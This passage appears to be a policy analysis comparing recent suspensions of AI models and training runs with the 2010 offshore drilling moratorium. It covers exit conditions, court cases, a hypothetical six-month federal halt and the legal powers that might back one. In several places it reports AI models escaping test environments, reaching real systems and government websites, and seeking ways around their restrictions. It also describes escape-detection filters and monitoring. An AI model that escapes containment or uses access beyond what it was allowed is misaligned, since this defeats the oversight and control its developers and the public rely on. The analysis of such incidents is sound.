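Anthropic found a similar problem in three of about 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity evaluations, in which models had left the test environment and reached real systems. It moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work and paused non-essential training, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报. In October it reported more unintended actions, some on government websites, and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. It also promised better monitoring and more frequent reports on its models' behavior, according to KFBK News Radio's *Anthropic Halts Internet Access Amid AI Model Issues* (2026).

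This suspension is very narrow. Training can continue, customers lose nothing, and engineers can still run many tests against copies of websites. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company has also built a filter that detects when a model is trying to escape from a test, blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. If that filter works, the company may be able to restore internet access for some tests with little opposition.

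### What ended them

Six of the seven suspensions have ended, at least in the main.

| Suspension | Condition for ending it | Who wanted it over | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy | A published list of demands | OpenAI, users, a deputy prime minister | Privacy controls and an age check |
| DeepSeek in South Korea | Better handling of personal data | DeepSeek | A revised privacy policy |
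| Grok in Southeast Asia | Safeguards against sexualised images | xAI and users | Limits on image editing |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | None published at first, then three commitments | Anthropic, its customers, developers | A new filter, reporting duties, the right to reimpose controls |
| OpenAI, summer | New security standards for research | Little visible pressure | Wider monitoring and stricter isolation |
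| OpenAI, September | A verified fix and more red-teaming | Little visible pressure | No live internet in training, reviews between stages |

Companies had changed something relevant in every case, which is more than the popular story about 2010 would suggest. But in the three company cases in the first table, the same people set the condition and decided whether they had met it. Officials who want to give way can also always cite some concession. The Italian case is the most convincing because the authority published its demands before OpenAI met them.

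None of the six suspensions seems to have had a fixed end date, so it makes little sense to ask whether any ended early. Salazar had set an end date for the drilling ban, and the ban ended 49 days before that date.

### How far the comparison with 2010 holds

Nobody seems to have published a detailed comparison of these suspensions with the drilling moratorium. The comparison has some merit because in 2010 and in most of these cases, officials or managers stopped an activity after something went wrong, then let it resume under new safeguards that outlasted the stop. But an AI company pausing its own research has very little in common with a government halting an industry. The June order is a much better match, though it covered one company and followed no disaster.

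The drilling ban and OpenAI's September pause differ most in who depended on the halted activity. The ban idled boats and rigs that had no other deepwater work in the Gulf. OpenAI's pause affected only its internal research, while ChatGPT and the service it sells to other developers kept running. OpenAI bore most of the burden itself, and described the pause as a competitive sacrifice, according to ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). There were no outside businesses comparable to the Louisiana boat companies, which sued over the drilling ban, to challenge the pause in court.

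The June order cut off a product that Anthropic said it had deployed to "hundreds of millions of people". That is far more people than worked on the Gulf's rigs, but most of the product's users had less to lose, because they could use Anthropic's older models, which the order did not cover, or switch to a competitor. The owner of a supply boat built for deepwater rigs has no such alternatives. An order against every advanced model would remove them for AI users too, and much of the software industry would immediately oppose it. The mild reaction to most AI suspensions so far is therefore a poor guide to how people would react to a general one.

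The government's legal position is also weaker for AI. Salazar had a statute and a regulation written for suspending work on oil leases, and judges argued about how well he had used them. The Commerce Department had to rely on export controls, which don't govern whether Americans may use a model. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), called the order an escalation in the use of these controls. Anthropic wants the government to have the power to block unsafe releases, but through a clear statutory process based on technical facts.

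The best recent exit condition is OpenAI's test for September, which named a particular gap and required more red-teaming. It was clearer than Salazar's "acceptable margin of safety", but OpenAI also said that it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", which could mean almost anything. Salazar ended the ban by moving the containment requirement into each permit, and OpenAI has similarly moved its safeguards into reviews of each model. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argues that structured safety documents should come before any further large reinforcement learning run, though it admits that these cannot yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power.

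The risk of activity moving elsewhere is harder to compare. Oil deposits stay where they are, and rigs were slow to leave the Gulf, but a customer can change AI models in an afternoon, and a user behind a national block can often get around it with software that hides their location. Training is less mobile because it needs huge data centers and the right chips. The more immediate worry is that competitors will carry on during a suspension. In August, while OpenAI's largest run was on hold, Anthropic said that it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. OpenAI has proposed shared thresholds that every company would have to meet before going further. But joint action by competitors carries legal risks, and public calls for a slowdown by the heads of both companies have already helped provoke an antitrust lawsuit,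 TechSpot reported.

A final difference, the speed at which AI improves, counts against long suspensions. A deepwater well was about as dangerous in November 2010 as in May, apart from whatever the new rules had changed, while AI models improve a great deal in six months. A halt aimed at a certain level of ability might look badly out of date by the time it ended, because developers elsewhere had passed that level or because safeguards had caught up with it.

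### What courts have said

No court seems to have ruled on any of the seven suspensions. The closest case is from March 2026, when Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked two government measures against Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the Pentagon about military use of its models. The Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk", and Trump had told all federal agencies to stop using its technology, according to Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026).

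Anthropic argued that the measures could cost it billions in revenue. Bloomberg Government reported in *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* (2026) that Lin granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March and put it on hold for seven days so that the government could appeal. The government appealed the following week. According to Mayrell (2026), a lawyer, the case went to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states.

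The measures were bans on government purchases rather than safety suspensions, but the ruling is still worth comparing with the one from June 2010. Feldman had objected to Salazar's explanation, so Salazar could write a better one and order the same thing again. A better explanation would not fix the problems Lin identified. According to The Decoder's *Federal judge blocks Trump's ban on Anthropic AI models*, she found that the government was punishing Anthropic for speaking publicly about the dispute, and that "nothing in the governing statute" allowed it to treat an American company as a saboteur for disagreeing.

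Anthropic sued in March but negotiated in June, perhaps because it thought the June order was easier to fix by talking or harder to challenge. It had its models back in less than three weeks, which was faster than a typical lawsuit but not much faster than Feldman's injunction.

Courts may soon be asked to order a suspension rather than block one. California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack and other escapes, under state laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. It seeks an injunction and penalties of $2,500 for each proven violation, according to EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026). The state alleges that OpenAI removed protections during tests and missed signs that its agents had escaped. If the state wins, a judge could set safety conditions for OpenAI's research and decide whether the company had met them, which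 nobody outside the company has been able to do so far.

### A hypothetical six-month halt

The following case is hypothetical. In March 2027, an AI agent escapes from a test at one American company and shuts down the appointment systems of several hospitals for three days. The Commerce Secretary issues a four-paragraph order requiring every company in the United States to stop training and offering models above a certain level of ability for six months. A group of small software firms sues. They build products on other companies' models and train none themselves, just as the boat companies that sued in 2010 held no leases.

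If a judge can review whether the government gave a reasoned explanation for the order, as Feldman did with the May Directive, the government would probably lose for much the same reasons. To win, it would need to have the following on file the day it issued the order.

| Feldman's complaint in 2010 | What the AI order's record would need |
|---|---|
| One company's accident did not justify stopping everyone | Evidence that other companies' models or test systems have the same fault |
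| The depth limits did not match | A definition of the banned class, with tests showing why the danger begins there |
| Nothing explained the six months | A timetable for the investigation and the new safeguards |
| Interior had not considered milder options | Reasons for rejecting each obvious alternative |
| The report misdescribed what experts had reviewed | Written expert opinions on the halt itself |

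The government could already present considerable evidence on the first point. The gap in OpenAI's filtering was a local mistake and is little evidence about anyone else's network. But models from both OpenAI and Anthropic have got out of test environments this year. If models from different companies tend to look for ways around their restrictions, then a gap in any company's defenses is dangerous. That tendency would be the equivalent of the shared blowout preventers. The escapes would be much weaker evidence about a company whose models had never behaved this way in similar tests, and such a company would surely raise that objection.

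Defining which AI models a suspension covers would be harder. OpenAI uses more than one threshold. It requires its new monitoring for tool-based training of models at or above the level of Sol, a less capable model than Astra, and reserves its strictest security for Astra and specialist hacking models. Both choices may be sensible, but if the government relied on evidence about the strongest models and then banned all models at or above the lower threshold, it would repeat the drilling ban's confusion between 1,000 feet and 500 feet.

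The companies would also point out that OpenAI fixed its September problem and restarted in 11 days, and ask why anyone should need six months. The government's best answer would be that OpenAI had also restarted after the summer, and a model reached the internet again within weeks. The government would still have to explain what it expected to happen in months two to six. It would also struggle to claim that no milder option existed, since it could ban live internet access during training, as OpenAI now does voluntarily, or let trusted customers keep using the models, as Lutnick did with Mythos 5 in June.

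Cost was the part of the drilling ban that Salazar handled worst. For an AI suspension, the government should multiply the cost of another accident by how much the halt would reduce its chance, and compare the result with the cost of the halt. If the halt would cost $30 billion and another accident $600 billion, the halt would have to reduce the chance of an accident by more than five percentage points to be worthwhile. These figures are invented, and nobody could estimate the real ones with much confidence. But writing them down would force the government to explain how the halt would make an accident less likely rather than just delay it. The halt might do so if companies spend the six months building better safeguards, but if they simply wait, the risk returns when they restart.

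A legally weak order would also harm the government more than the one in 2010 did. Feldman's injunction put no rigs back to work, but AI companies could react much faster. Anthropic restored Fable 5 the day after the controls ended, so a 20-day gap between two orders might give customers nearly three weeks of normal service. A company might also finish an important training run in that time. The government would therefore need its full reasons ready when it issued the first order, when it would know least about what had happened.

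### Which powers could support it

It isn't clear that any current US law would support such an order. Export controls are the obvious candidate because the government has just used them. Congress exempted most decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from ordinary review under the Administrative Procedure Act, so Feldman's main argument might not be available. Without it, the plaintiffs would have to argue that the order violated the Constitution or exceeded the statute, and they would have a strong case on the second point. The controls cover sending technology abroad or giving foreigners access to it. They do not obviously let the government forbid an American company to train a model with American staff and sell it to American customers. A partial ban in June cut off all users only because Anthropic could not tell which ones were foreign, and companies have since had time to start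 checking nationality.

Other federal powers fit even less well. The president's emergency economic powers depend on a foreign threat, so they would not cover an accident in a California test environment. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices, but it normally does so company by company and has to prove its case. Courts have also become warier of agencies that find sweeping new powers in old statutes, and judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, as *Chevron* required. A judge might therefore rule that the government lacked the authority to order a halt without considering whether its reasons were good. The safest basis for a halt on this scale would be a new act of Congress that specifies who can order it, on what evidence and for how long.

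The European Union has a more direct power. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict it, withdraw it from the EU market or recall it, and can fine a provider that refuses. The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began to apply in August 2026. It would have to make a case against each model instead of banning a class, and EU law would require it to give reasons and keep the measure proportionate. If the accident involved personal data, national privacy regulators could also use the power that Italy used in 2023. These powers could keep a model away from European customers for six months, but they would do little to stop a company from training the next one in Texas.
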